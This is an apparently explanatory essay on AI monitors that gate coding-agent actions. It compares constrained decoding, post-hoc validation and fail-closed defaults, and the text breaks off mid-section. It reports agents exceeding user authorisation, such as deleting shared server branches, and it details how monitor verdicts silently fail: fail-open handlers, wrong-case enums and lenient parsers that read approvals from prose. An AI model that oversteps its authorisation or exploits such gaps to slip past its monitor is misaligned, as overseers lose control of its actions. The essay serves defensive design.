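# Constrained decoding, post-hoc validation and fail-closed defaults for AI monitors with structured outputs

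## How a model's verdict becomes an automated action

An AI monitor is a model that judges an input, an output or a proposed action against a written policy. Companies use monitors to supervise AI agents, which are language models that run commands and operate other software on a user's behalf. The monitor returns a verdict, a short machine-readable decision such as allow, deny or escalate. Ordinary code, called the gate, reads the verdict and allows or blocks the action. Usually no person sees the exchange, so safety depends on both the monitor's judgement and the text processing that passes its verdict to the gate.

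Until recently, a person reviewed the agent's actions, often carelessly. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accept 93% of the permission prompts they see, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and people who click "approve" that often stop paying close attention. Anthropic has since made a monitor the default reviewer for subscribers on four of its plans, as it announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. OpenAI offers a similar reviewer, Auto-review, for its coding agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reported that sessions with the reviewer stop for human approval roughly 200 times less often than sessions with manual approval. The reviewer is a separate model because the main agent is optimised to finish the user's task, which creates pressure to treat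 an approval boundary as an obstacle.

### From a command to a verdict

One case from Anthropic's internal incident log can serve as an example throughout. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work within a code project, and it can exist on the user's machine, on a shared server, or both. The agent listed the branches on the server, matched their names against a pattern and issued a command to delete the matches. Anthropic wants its monitor to block this because the request was vague, the deletion is irreversible, and the user may have meant only the local copies.

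Most actions never reach a monitor. Claude Code allows file reads and edits inside the project folder without review. Codex confines its agent to a sandbox, a restricted part of the machine with no network access by default, and reviews only requests to act outside it. In an illustrative snapshot from Trębacz and colleagues, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox. The monitor reviewed the other 720 and denied seven. Deleting a branch on a server takes a shell command and a network connection, so in either product the command goes to the monitor if the monitor is on. In Codex, the monitor is off by default, and such requests go to the user instead.

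Software then builds the monitor's prompt from the policy, the proposed command and some record of the conversation. Designers choose how much of the record to include. Anthropic removes the agent's messages and tool results so that the agent's justifications and hostile text in files cannot sway the monitor. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a fuller transcript that includes tool results but omits the agent's hidden reasoning.

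The monitor answers in tokens, the units in which a language model processes text. A token can be a character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark, and OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* estimates that tokens average about four characters in English. The model produces one token at a time. It predicts what comes next, uses that prediction to select a token from its vocabulary, adds the token to the text and repeats these steps. Microsoft's *Understanding tokens* gives a short introduction to the process.

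The model assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary. Suppose the monitor has written everything up to its decision on the branch deletion, and the next token is "deny" with an invented probability of 0.80, "allow" with 0.15 and "escalate" with 0.04. The remaining 0.01 is spread over the rest of the vocabulary, including words the gate does not recognise. Constrained decoding removes those words before a token is selected, but "allow" remains available. If the software samples in proportion to the probabilities, about one run in seven will approve the deletion. Text the monitor has already written affects the tokens that follow, so an explanation can influence the decision only if it comes first.

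### The running schema

Monitors often write their verdicts in JSON, a text format in which an object consists of named fields and their values. A schema is a formal description of the fields, types and values that a JSON object may have, and JSON Schema is the usual notation for writing one. A small schema for the branch example has three fields:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "rationale": {"type": "string"},
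    "risk": {"type": "string",
             "enum": ["low", "medium", "high", "critical"]},
    "decision": {"type": "string",
                 "enum": ["allow", "deny", "escalate"]}
  },
  "required": ["rationale", "risk", "decision"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

`enum` lists the only permitted values. Every field under `required` must appear, and the last line rules out any other fields. The four risk levels match those in OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. Under that policy, low-risk and medium-risk actions can go ahead where the rules allow, high-risk actions need enough authorisation from the user and must not match any deny rule, and critical-risk actions never run.

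A good verdict on the deletion would be:

```json
{
  "rationale": "The user asked to clean up old branches, not to delete shared ones on the server.",
  "risk": "high",
  "decision": "deny"
}
```

The output is under 150 characters, or about 35 tokens. The rationale is kept short because Anthropic's developer guide, *Structured outputs*, warns that a field asking for the model's step-by-step reasoning may cause the model to refuse, and recommends asking for a short explanation. The rationale is also a required field because Anthropic's system writes required fields before optional ones, so an optional rationale would come after the decision it was meant to inform. OpenAI's system follows the order of the schema and requires every field, according to OpenAI's *Structured outputs*.

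The receiving program gets the verdict as a string. A parser converts the string into an object, or raises an error if the text is not valid JSON. A validator then checks the object against the schema. The gate reads the `decision` field and, if it finds "deny", does not run the command. The gate does not use the rationale, but the software may pass it on. When Codex denies a command, it returns the rationale to the agent with an instruction not to pursue the same outcome by a workaround.

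Real monitors vary this pattern. *Beyond Content Safety* (Wang, Zhou et al., 2026) describes a monitor that checks another model's reasoning step by step. Its JSON verdict has five fields: an error flag, an error type, a confidence score, a quotation locating the error and an explanation. If the flag is true, the software interrupts the other model immediately. The flag comes first and the explanation last, the reverse of their order in the running schema. Some monitors don't use JSON. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *gpt-oss-safeguard* describes a classifier that reasons in prose and ends its reply with VIOLATION or SAFE, which a wrapper converts to false or true respectively. The quick first stage of Claude Code's monitor outputs a single token, yes or no.

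### How the path fails

The path from command to gate can break in at least six ways.

| Failure | In the branch example | Does it raise an error? |
|---|---|---|
| Malformed text | The monitor leaves out a quotation mark: `"decision": "deny}` | Yes, in the parser |
| Truncation | The output reaches its token limit halfway through the rationale | Yes, in the parser |
| Refusal in prose | The monitor writes "I can't help with this request" | Only if the code parses the reply or checks for a refusal |
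| Timeout | No answer arrives before the deadline | Yes, if the code sets a deadline |
| Wrong but valid verdict | The monitor writes `"decision": "allow"` | No |
| Correct verdict that never reaches the gate | The monitor writes "deny", but the gate reads a different field and runs the command | No |

Malformed text, truncation, refusals and timeouts all leave the gate without a verdict it can read. Constrained decoding does not prevent all of these failures. Anthropic says that output may still not match the schema if the model refuses or the response is truncated. Truncation can affect even a monitor whose verdict is very short, because a model's hidden reasoning counts towards the same output limit as its visible answer. A refusal is easy to overlook because Anthropic's servers return it with status code 200, the standard web code for a successful request. OpenAI puts refusals in a separate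 field, which helps only if the developer's code checks that field. A monitor is probably more exposed to refusals than most applications because it reads the sort of material that provokes them.

An error only protects anyone if some code acts on it. A system fails closed if it blocks the action when the check does not produce a usable verdict, and fails open if it lets the action run. OpenAI's Codex fails closed when it cannot build the prompt, when the review session breaks down, and when it cannot parse the reply. It also blocks the action after a timeout, but it reports timeouts separately and tells the agent that a timeout alone does not prove danger. A developer can just as easily write an error handler that substitutes "allow" and records nothing, even when the parser has correctly detected the error.

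Small choices in the gate's code can also let a denied command run. Anthropic does not guarantee the capitalisation of `enum` values, and a response with the wrong capitals completes normally, with no error. A gate might stop the command if the decision equals "deny" and otherwise run it. If the model returns "Deny", that gate deletes the branch. A gate that runs the command only if the decision equals "allow" would block it. The capitalisation problem typically affects a word after a space, so a one-word value like "deny" is less likely to be affected.

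A wrong but valid verdict passes the parser and the validator, and the gate acts on it. OpenAI says that schema-compliant outputs "can still contain mistakes". How often monitors make such mistakes depends heavily on the test. Anthropic ran its monitor on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorised, and the monitor let through 17% of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. Trębacz and colleagues found that the Codex reviewer correctly denied 90.3% of synthetic cases of overeager behaviour, missing about one in ten. The two figures cannot be used to rank the products, because one test used a few dozen real incidents and the other used constructed ones, but both show that wrong approvals are common enough to matter in widely used systems.

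The remaining failure in the table lies entirely in the surrounding software. Liao (2026), in *Monitor-Validity Failures*, reproduced a fault in NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for adding safety checks to language-model applications. A detector found a forbidden pattern in the output and returned a positive result, but the toolkit allowed the output because no code connected that result to the decision to block. After developers added the connection, the toolkit blocked the same test input. The detector was a simple pattern matcher, but the same fault would have discarded a language model's verdict. Liao confirmed 18 cases, across 11 groups of software projects, in which safety evidence or a positive result did not reach where it was needed. In 14 of them, the fault affected an enforcement decision. Liao selected cases for being reproducible, so the count does not indicate how common such faults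 are.

These last two kinds of failure lead directly to a silent policy bypass, in which the system runs an action the policy forbids and reports no error. Some similar failures fall outside this definition. If the monitor times out and the gate lets a harmless request through, the system has failed open, but no forbidden action has run. If the gate deletes the branch after a parser error but also alerts an engineer, the policy has been breached, but not silently, and the engineer may be able to restore the branch. An unusable verdict on a forbidden action causes a silent bypass only if the gate fails open and hides the error, whereas a wrong "allow" causes one even if the gate works correctly.

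### Three places to put the protection

Designers can intervene at different points on this path. At each generation step, constrained decoding removes every token that would break the schema, so the monitor cannot write malformed JSON. With post-hoc validation, the model writes freely, and code then parses and checks the finished output. If the output is invalid, the code repairs it or queries the model again. A fail-closed default blocks the action whenever no usable verdict arrives.

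Constrained decoding is harder to justify if a model judges less accurately when it must answer in a set format, a loss known as the format tax. Experiments are needed to show whether this loss occurs in safety verdicts and whether a monitor can avoid it by reasoning freely before it commits to a decision. There is also disagreement about how much schema validation helps, since a mistaken "allow" still fits the schema, and about how much legitimate work a gate should hold up in order to block on every failure. For safety, the most important measure of a design is how few forbidden actions it lets run unnoticed.

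A developer can combine all three by constraining the output, checking it again on arrival, and blocking the command if the monitor times out, so the dispute is over which of them provides the safety and which mainly reduces retries and interruptions. Constrained decoding does not ensure that an answer arrives on time, and a fail-closed gate will still allow a harmful deletion if the monitor approves it in valid JSON.

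## The case for constraining generation to a schema

Supporters of constrained decoding would rather prevent malformed verdicts than detect them afterwards. If the monitor can write only "allow", "deny" or "escalate" in the decision field, the gate needs no code to interpret a stray word, and a missing quotation mark never forces a second request. OpenAI lists "No need to validate or retry incorrectly formatted responses" among the benefits of its structured-output feature. In *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform*, Anthropic promises the exact structure the developer defines "without any impact to model performance". Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Constrained Decoding* that a suitable constraint can even make answers more accurate, because it shifts probability from invalid answers to valid ones.

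### From schema to mask

The software first converts the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that defines every acceptable output. Without optional spaces, a grammar for the running schema looks like this:

```
verdict  ::= '{"rationale":' string ',"risk":' risk ',"decision":' decision '}'
risk     ::= '"low"' | '"medium"' | '"high"' | '"critical"'
decision ::= '"allow"' | '"deny"' | '"escalate"'
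```

A vertical bar separates alternatives, and `string` stands for any quoted text that follows JSON's rules. The grammar also fixes the order of the fields, which JSON Schema does not.

Next, the software turns the grammar into an automaton, a set of states with rules for moving between them as each character arrives. The current state records how far the text has got through the grammar. Once the monitor has written `"decision":"`, the automaton accepts only a, d or e as the next character. It has no rule for b, so text that begins "block" there can never become a valid verdict. If the next character is d, the automaton moves to a state that accepts only e, and so on to the end of "deny".

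The running schema needs only a finite number of states because its fields do not nest. A format in which objects can contain similar objects to any depth needs a parser that also tracks open brackets. Outlines, an open-source library for constrained decoding, therefore uses more than one engine. It defaults to outlines_core for JSON schemas and llguidance for more general grammars, according to dottxt's *Structured Generation Backends*.

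The automaton reads characters, but the model writes tokens, and a single token may run past the end of a word by containing both "deny" and its closing quotation mark. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) identifies this mismatch as the main source of complexity in building such systems. In principle, the software tests every token in the vocabulary against the current state. It permits a token if the automaton can read all its characters and still reach a valid ending. At the start of the decision value, "d", "de" and "deny" pass if the vocabulary contains them, while "Deny" and "block" fail. The results form a mask, a list with one yes-or-no entry for each token. Developers can do much of this computation in advance, which keeps the delay at each step small.

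The software applies the mask to the model's scores for the next token and then renormalises, which means rescaling the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1:

```
q(t) = p(t) / Z    if the mask permits token t
q(t) = 0           if it does not

Z = the sum of p(t) over all permitted tokens
```

p(t) is the model's probability for a token, given the prompt and the output so far, and q(t) is its probability after masking. In the branch example, words outside the schema had a combined probability of 0.01, so if each decision is a single token, Z is 0.99. Masking raises "deny" from 0.80 to 0.808 and "allow" from 0.15 to 0.152, and leaves "escalate" at about 0.04. "Deny" remains a little over five times as likely as "allow", because dividing by Z scales every permitted token's probability by the same factor. After the monitor writes "deny", the grammar permits only the characters that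 close the verdict, so the model's probabilities no longer affect the output.

This procedure requires the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary at every step. In 2023, hosted services such as OpenAI's did not give customers access to all of these probabilities, and *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) concluded that the method could not work with such services. The providers now run the method on their own servers.

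### What the providers promise

OpenAI launched Structured Outputs in 2024, combining constrained decoding with training on complicated schemas. *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* reported that a new version of GPT-4o matched the required schema in 100% of OpenAI's tests, compared with less than 40% for an older GPT-4 model. The score doesn't measure whether the answers were right.

OpenAI promises in its current guide that responses will "always" adhere to the developer's schema, apart from the refusals and truncated replies described earlier. It recommends the feature over the older JSON mode, which ensures valid JSON but not any particular fields. In JSON mode, a model can also obey the grammar without ever answering. If the prompt does not ask for JSON, the model may produce spaces and line breaks until it reaches its token limit, since JSON allows them between elements. In *OpenAI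 structured outputs*, Simon Willison quotes OpenAI's Ted Sanders as calling failures under both features "rarer but more catastrophic", because a confused model can get stuck in a loop of technically valid text. In a monitor, such a loop would end in truncation or a timeout and leave the gate without a usable verdict.

Anthropic compiles each schema into a grammar and keeps the result for 24 hours after its last use. The first request with a new schema is slower, and compilation can take up to 180 seconds before it times out. This delay could exceed the gate's deadline, so developers of a monitor would do well to send a test request before relying on a new schema. Besides applying the mask, Anthropic adds instructions to the prompt that describe the format. Some of its software libraries also add post-hoc validation, checking the finished response against the developer's original schema,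 partly because the grammar does not cover every schema feature.

Google's *Structured outputs* describes responses that adhere to a supplied JSON Schema and promises "predictable, type-safe results". In one example, which resembles a monitor's verdict, the model decides whether a message is spam and fills in a different set of fields for each answer. The sample code then validates the reply.

Developers who run their own models can use vLLM, an open-source program for serving language models. vLLM's *Structured Outputs* says the program can restrict output to a JSON schema, a grammar, a text pattern or a fixed list of choices. A monitor could use the last option to return only "allow", "deny" or "escalate", without JSON. The document recommends describing the schema in the prompt as well, because this usually improves results. It also warns that the constraint may switch off for Qwen3 Coder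 models with reasoning enabled, unless the operator sets an extra option. The monitor's output would then be unconstrained without its developer realizing, so a gate that relies on the constraint still needs code to handle malformed text.

### Why masking cannot make a correct answer less likely

The theorem of Nguyen and colleagues compares two runs with the same prompt, the same required output format and the same reasoning. The only difference is whether the software applies a mask to the final answer. Let P(Y\*) be the probability that the model writes the correct answer, Y\*, without a mask. Masking divides the probability of each token in Y\* by the value of Z at that step, so for an answer of T tokens:

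```
P_masked(Y*) = P(Y*) / (Z1 × Z2 × ... × ZT)
```

No value of Z can exceed 1, so the division cannot make the probability smaller.

Invented probabilities can show the size of the effect in the branch example, assuming that the monitor's rationale is fixed and the correct verdict is "high" for risk and "deny" for the decision. The model writes "high" with probability 0.70 and puts 0.03 on words outside the list, such as "severe". It then writes "deny" with probability 0.80 and puts 0.01 on unlisted words. It then closes the object with probability 0.95 and starts a forbidden fourth field with probability 0.05. Without a mask, the chance of the correct verdict is 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.95, or 53.2%. With a mask, that chance is divided by the product of the Z values, 0.97 × 0.99 × 0.95, or 0.912, which raises it to 58.3%.

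The proof assumes that at least one permitted token has a positive probability at every step, since otherwise the software would have nothing to select. It also assumes that the correct answer satisfies the constraint. Masking improves accuracy only if it removes some probability along the path to the correct answer, so a model that already follows the format perfectly gains nothing. The proof concerns random sampling, but the guarantee also holds when the software always takes the most probable token. If that method would have produced the correct answer without a mask, every token in the answer is permitted and is still the most probable after masking.

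A developer can easily break the assumption that the correct answer satisfies the constraint. Models often wrap their JSON in a Markdown code fence, the markers that display text as code. Many programs strip the fence, but a mask built from the schema blocks it. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not apply if the developer would accept fenced JSON but the schema doesn't allow it. Their scoring treated fenced JSON as a failure. On a set of school mathematics problems, the model Gemma2-9B produced JSON that passed this strict test 0.2% of the time without a mask and 100% with one. A more lenient parser might have closed part of that gap.

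Tokenisation can break the same assumption. The theorem treats an answer as a particular sequence of tokens, and a crude constraint may rule out the sequence the model would normally use, even though that sequence spells out valid text. *Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (2024) found that this mismatch can significantly reduce accuracy. It proposed DOMINO, which enforces the grammar while interfering as little as possible with the model's choice of tokens.

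The theorem has a further limit for monitors because it counts unreadable and wrong answers as equally bad, whereas a fail-closed gate blocks the action when it cannot read the answer. If the monitor answers the branch request with an unrecognised word, the gate correctly blocks the deletion. Masking instead redistributes the probability of such words among the permitted decisions, including "allow". In the running example, this raises the chance of a wrong approval only from 15% to 15.2%. If half the model's probability lay on unrecognised words, however, masking would double the chances of both approval and denial. The theorem therefore guarantees that masking makes correct verdicts no less likely, but not that fewer forbidden actions run.

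### Format, validity and reasoning constraints

How much a mask can help depends on what it removes. Nguyen and colleagues divide constraints into three types. A format constraint enforces only the structure, such as braces and field names, and allows any text as the answer. A validity constraint also uses knowledge of the task to limit the answer. For example, if a competition's answers are always whole numbers from 0 to 999, the mask can exclude everything else. The lists of permitted risk levels and decisions in the running schema are validity constraints.

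A validity constraint can correct an answer as well as its format. In one example from Nguyen and colleagues, a model had to join the last letters of four names. It correctly found o, y, a and a in its reasoning but answered "oya". When the mask required exactly four letters, it answered "oyaa". They describe validity constraints as "a near-guaranteed, near-zero-cost gain", and in their tests, mostly on letter puzzles like this one, these constraints improved accuracy more consistently than format constraints did. Restricting a monitor to a list of decisions helps much less, because "allow" has to stay on the list even when it is wrong.

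A reasoning constraint controls how the model reaches its answer, for example by making it begin with "Let's think step by step". A monitor's developer might require every rationale to begin by stating what the user authorised. The theorem gives no assurance about such constraints because it holds the reasoning fixed. Their effect can range from certain failure, if they exclude every good line of reasoning, to certain success, if they permit only good ones. Real constraints permit some good and some bad reasoning, so their effect can't be predicted in general.

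The theorem only partly covers the running schema, for the same reason. The rationale is a field in the JSON object, so the mask is active while the monitor writes it. The mask permits almost any text there, but the rationale may still differ from what the monitor would have written without the mask. The guarantee covers only the risk level and the decision that follow a given rationale. Experimenters disagree about whether reasoning inside JSON reduces accuracy, and dottxt attributed an early report of a loss to unfair comparisons.

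Constrained decoding may help small models more than large ones. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) found that Gemma-2-2B benefited more than the much larger Qwen-2.5-32B when the constraint matched the code the task required. Developers who choose a small monitor for speed may therefore gain more from a schema, although the experiments tested programming, not monitor verdicts.

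### How masking can distort the choice between valid outputs

The main technical objection to masking is that it is applied one token at a time. The mask checks whether a valid ending is still possible, but doesn't account for how likely the model is to reach one. Every output will be valid, but the relative frequencies of valid outputs may differ from those the model would produce without the mask.

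A different schema might put the decision first and require a second field to name a policy rule from a fixed list. Without constraints, a model might write "allow" with probability 0.9, but then usually fill the rule field with "none", which is not on the list, and name a listed rule only one time in ten. It would write "deny" with probability 0.1 and then always name a listed rule.

Masking does not change the probabilities of "allow" and "deny", because either can begin a valid output. The monitor still writes "allow" 90% of the time, and the mask then forces it to name a listed rule. Conditioning on whole valid outputs instead means discarding every invalid output and rescaling the model's probabilities for the rest. "Allow" followed by a valid rule has probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and "deny" followed by a valid rule has probability 0.1 × 1 = 0.10. Out of the total of 0.19, "allow" accounts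 for about 47% and "deny" for about 53%.

The table gives the chance of a valid output with the correct decision under each method.

| Correct decision | One attempt without a mask | Masking | Conditioning on whole valid outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 9% | 90% | 47% |
| Deny | 10% | 10% | 53% |

The theorem holds in both rows, since masking never does worse than a single free attempt, but it does not show that masking is the best way to obtain a valid output. When the correct decision is "deny", rejection sampling, which generates freely and starts again after each invalid output, would be right 53% of the time, against 10% for masking. Rejection sampling reproduces the conditioned distribution exactly, but here it would need about five attempts on average.

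However, masking is sometimes a better guide to the model's judgement than conditioning. In this example, the model favours "allow" by nine to one, and conditioning reduces that preference only because the model has difficulty filling in the rule field. The reduction is useful if that difficulty indicates that the policy gives no basis for the approval. But if the list lacks an entry for harmless actions, masking is more accurate, and the developer should add the entry.

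The objection goes back to *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, by Park, Wang and colleagues (2024). They prompted Mixtral-8x7B for a string of zeros and ones ending in 1, and about 90% of its outputs did end in 1. They then imposed a grammar that accepted any five-digit string starting with 1, but only 00000 among those starting with 0. Under masking, the proportion ending in 1 fell to 30%. The model started with 0 about as often as with 1, and after a 0 the mask forced it to complete 00000, which it would almost never have written without the mask. Conditioning is clearly better in this case, because masking favours a string that doesn't end in 1 as the prompt required.

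*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a version that is easy to check by hand. If the model has no preference between digits, each of the 17 strings that the grammar accepts should have a probability of 1/17. Masking instead gives 00000 a probability of 1/2 and divides the other half among the remaining 16 strings.

### Sampling methods that look further ahead

Grammar-aligned decoding is the name that Park and colleagues gave to the task of sampling from the conditioned distribution. Every output must be valid, and valid outputs must keep their relative probabilities. If the model finds one valid output twice as likely as another, the sampler should produce it twice as often. At each step, this means multiplying a token's probability by the chance that an unconstrained continuation would end validly:

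```
q*(t) = p(t) × c(t) / (the sum of p(u) × c(u) over all tokens u)
```

Park and colleagues call c(t) the expected future grammaticality. Masking amounts to rounding any c(t) above zero up to 1. In the example with the rule field, c is 0.1 for "allow" and 1 for "deny", and the formula gives the 47% and 53% found above. Calculating c exactly would usually require the probability of every possible continuation, which is impractical.

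Their algorithm, ASAp, estimates c from repeated attempts. The first attempt uses ordinary masking. ASAp then adds up the probability that the mask removed and lowers its estimate of c for each prefix of the output. After producing 00000 once, it calculates that valid strings starting with 0 have a combined probability of about two in ten billion, so it almost never starts a string with 0 again. The estimates never fall below the true values, and Park and colleagues proved that they converge to those values as the number of attempts grows.

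ASAp is a poor fit for a monitor. On the first attempt it is no better than masking, and *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) notes that it can take thousands of samples to start converging. A monitor normally produces one verdict per action, and each new action changes the prompt and therefore the probabilities that ASAp has to learn.

Later methods reduce this problem. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (2025) generates output without forcing it into the grammar and rules out beginnings that have already led to errors. Its samples follow the conditioned distribution exactly. Other researchers use Markov chain Monte Carlo, which repeatedly proposes a change to an output and accepts or rejects it, or sequential Monte Carlo, which develops several partial outputs at once and drops unpromising ones. All of these methods need extra generation, which delays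 the gate. In trials by Özgü and colleagues, adaptive rejection sampling discarded 44% to 62% of its attempts.

Özgü and colleagues do most of the work before the monitor is in use. Their method, SHIM, trains a small model on 1,000 unconstrained outputs to predict whether an output will end validly, given the current position in the grammar and the candidate token. During generation, SHIM multiplies each permitted token's probability by that prediction. On average, this brought the output distribution four to five times closer to the conditioned one than masking did, by a standard statistical measure. SHIM took at most 1.25 times as long as masking, while ASAp took up to 20 times as long. The tests used database queries and low-level logical expressions, but the approach could suit monitors because a monitor's schema stays the same from one action to the next. *GrammarRL* (2026) instead trains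 the language model itself with the mask on, and rewards complete outputs so that the model can learn which beginnings lead to good outputs under the constraint.

For many monitors, the distortion may be too small to justify any of this. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026), which shares two authors with *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, attributed an average loss of 3.9 percentage points in openly available models to the request for a format and only 1.6 to the mask.

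Field order also limits the problem. Masking distorts a choice only when the options differ in their chance of ending validly. In the running schema, the decision comes last, and a quotation mark and a brace complete the verdict after either "allow" or "deny". Once the rationale and risk level are written, masking and conditioning therefore give almost the same probabilities for the decision. A schema that puts the decision first, with several restricted fields after it, is much more prone to this distortion.

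## The case for free generation followed by validation

Supporters of post-hoc validation would rather see a malformed verdict than have the problem behind it hidden. A monitor that writes freely can reason as it likes, object that the request makes no sense, or decline to answer. Code then checks whether the reply contains a usable verdict. Sam Lijin's *Structured Outputs Create False Confidence* argued forcefully for this approach in December 2025. Lijin works at BoundaryML, which has an interest in the argument because it develops BAML, an open-source language with a parser that extracts structured data from free text.

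Lijin's main point is that a constraint can change the form of an error without removing it. If a confused model writes freely, its reply may fail to parse, and developers can count the failures. Under a constraint, the same confusion produces a well-formed object with poor contents, and developers may learn of the error only when users complain. A monitor's users may not notice a wrong approval until they see the damage.

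In one of Lijin's examples, a program asks a model to extract data from a receipt, but the user has uploaded a picture of an elephant. A model bound to a receipt schema has to fill in the fields anyway, when it could have pointed out the mistake if it were writing freely. The same could happen to a monitor that receives an empty or corrupted command, although the running schema lets it choose "escalate". Lijin objects that developers cannot foresee every kind of error, and that dwelling on errors in the prompt makes the model report more of them. This matters less for a monitor, because the gate only has to detect that approval is missing, whatever the reason.

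Lijin's evidence that constraints make answers worse is weak. GPT-5.2 read a quantity of bananas as 1 with structured outputs and correctly as 0.46 without them, but in the published code, only the unconstrained prompt included an instruction to explain the reasoning. The schema also accepted decimals, so the constraint did not rule out 0.46. The error may have come from the missing explanation rather than the constraint. BoundaryML also reported 93.63% accuracy for its parser and 91.37% for constrained decoding on a function-calling test, but it used GPT-4o in 2024 and had not repeated the test. After criticism, Lijin conceded that constrained decoding does not always give bad outputs, and argued instead that it makes bad outputs easy to mistake for good ones.

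### Checks beyond the grammar

Ordinary code can compare one field with another, and compare the verdict with the command itself. Suppose the developer adds a required `target` field to the running schema, and the monitor returns this:

```json
{
  "rationale": "The user approved deleting this branch.",
  "target": "release-2",
  "risk": "critical",
  "decision": "allow"
}
```

The verdict satisfies the schema, but its values contradict each other under the OpenAI policy described earlier, which never lets critical-risk actions run, so code can reject that pair. If the risk were "high", "allow" could be correct only with enough authorisation from the user, so the code would need to look for a record of the user's approval. The code can also check whether "release-2" appears in the command. If the command deletes only "old-login" and "old-search", the monitor has approved an action that isn't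 in the command.

A grammar could handle the first of these checks. The running schema has only twelve combinations of risk and decision, so the developer could exclude "critical" with "allow". After writing "critical", the monitor would have to choose "deny" or "escalate". This would prevent the approval but also hide the contradiction, which might have shown the developer that the prompt was unclear. The branch names are harder to build into a grammar because they change with every command. The developer would need a new grammar each time, and compiling one can delay the verdict.

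Checking a model's output against a record can catch many errors. *CausalOdyssey* (Chen, 2026) describes a system that uses Gemma 4 26B to help diagnose rare diseases. One component writes a summary for the clinician, and code checks that every symptom, gene and disease it cites appears in the system's record of the case. If the check fails, the system retries once with the validator's feedback. If the second summary also fails, a fixed template replaces it. Only 279 of 1,122 patients received a summary written by the model. The other 75.1% received the template, mainly because the model had invented plausible citations that a JSON grammar would have accepted.

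Another component of Chen's system works more like a monitor. It confirms, flags or refutes the leading diagnosis and gives a short rationale, which may cite only symptoms in the evidence supplied. If the rationale cites anything else, the system issues no verdict. The system issued verdicts for 1,108 of 1,119 diagnoses, a failure rate of about 1%. The contrast suggests that a short verdict on a fixed set of evidence is much easier to validate than a long summary, although the two components also had different tasks.

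In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, Wahi (2026) describes systems, mostly for reviewing legal and commercial documents, in which one model repeatedly rewrites another's prompt to improve its performance. Wahi's rule is that a rejection by code overrides an approval by a model, and never the reverse. In a monitor, code could change an "allow" to a "deny" but not a "deny" to an "allow".

Such checks catch only the problems their developers thought of. Over about fifty rounds of rewriting, Wahi's automatic safeguards stopped or reversed 13 changes. Six of these had passed both the initial code checks and a model's review, and the system reversed them only after a new test showed worse performance. A gate can't rely on a test like that, because the action would already have run. Wahi also found that the prompt and the validator no longer matched. The prompt allowed three new examples per change,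 but the code rejected any change with more than one, so a model could follow its instructions and still have its change rejected.

A developer can run all of these checks on constrained output too, so they are a strong argument for validation but not for removing the mask. The distinctive benefit of free generation is that a malformed reply can reveal a problem, but software must then handle that reply.

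### Repair, re-ask or reject

Suppose the monitor answers the branch request like this:

```
The request is vague, so here is my verdict:
{"rationale": "The user may have meant only local branches.",
 "risk": "high", "decision": "deny}
```

The parser raises an error because the reply begins with a sentence and lacks a quotation mark near the end. The software can respond in three ways.

- **Repair:** Code removes the opening sentence, adds the quotation mark and validates the result. This takes almost no time, and it is safe here because "deny" is the only permitted value that fits.
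- **Re-ask:** The software sends the request again, usually with the parser's error message. This costs another model call, and the monitor makes a fresh decision.
- **Reject:** The software reports that it has no usable verdict, and a gate that fails closed blocks the deletion.

Re-asking is risky when the broken reply contains a clear denial. With the invented probabilities used earlier, a fresh request has a 15% chance of returning "allow", so a missing quotation mark could turn a correct denial into an approval. Developers can reduce this risk by accepting a repaired "deny" but requiring an "allow" to arrive intact. A mistaken repair would then only block an action unnecessarily.

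A validator that refuses all repairs can reject many replies for their formatting alone. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026), a strict parser rejected 211 of 612 replies from a model judge only because Markdown code fences surrounded the JSON. The researchers left the fences in place because removing them would have changed the output rules they had set in advance. That makes sense in an experiment, but a gate with the same parser would stop about a third of all actions over harmless punctuation.

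Repair becomes dangerous when code has to guess the decision. BAML's parser can handle missing quotation marks and commas, and it converts values to the types that the schema requires. This is useful for receipts, but a monitor's developer needs to draw a line between fixing punctuation and choosing a verdict. These invented examples show how lenient rules can produce an approval:

| Monitor's reply | Lenient rule | Result |
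|---|---|---|
| The output stops after `"decision": "` | Fill an incomplete field with its default | "allow", if that is the default |
| "I would not allow this deletion." | Take the first permitted word | "allow" |
| `"decision": "not allowed"` | Choose the permitted value that the text contains | "allow" |
| "A careless reviewer might return `{"decision": "allow"}`, but" and then the output stops | Take the last complete object | "allow" |

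The last example is a particular risk for monitors that reason before they answer. The reasoning may discuss a possible verdict or quote hostile text that contains one. If truncation removes the real verdict, a parser that searches the whole reply may find the wrong object.

Similar mistakes occur in published tests. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks. One benchmark's code took the first answer letter in a prose explanation as the model's choice. Another set an output limit of five tokens, below the hosting service's minimum of 16, so every request to GPT-5.4 failed. The scoring code then searched the error messages for answer letters and gave the model 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, GPT-5.4 scored 81.4%. A gate that searches for "allow" could similarly treat an error message such as "request not allowed"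 as approval.

Strict matching rules can distort results just as badly. Berriche and colleagues scored one model's answers at 0.3% when the whole output had to match the correct answer, and at 80.0% when only the beginning had to match. Developers therefore need to test the parser on real replies, including malformed ones, before they trust the verdicts or the failure rate.

### How often verdicts fail to parse

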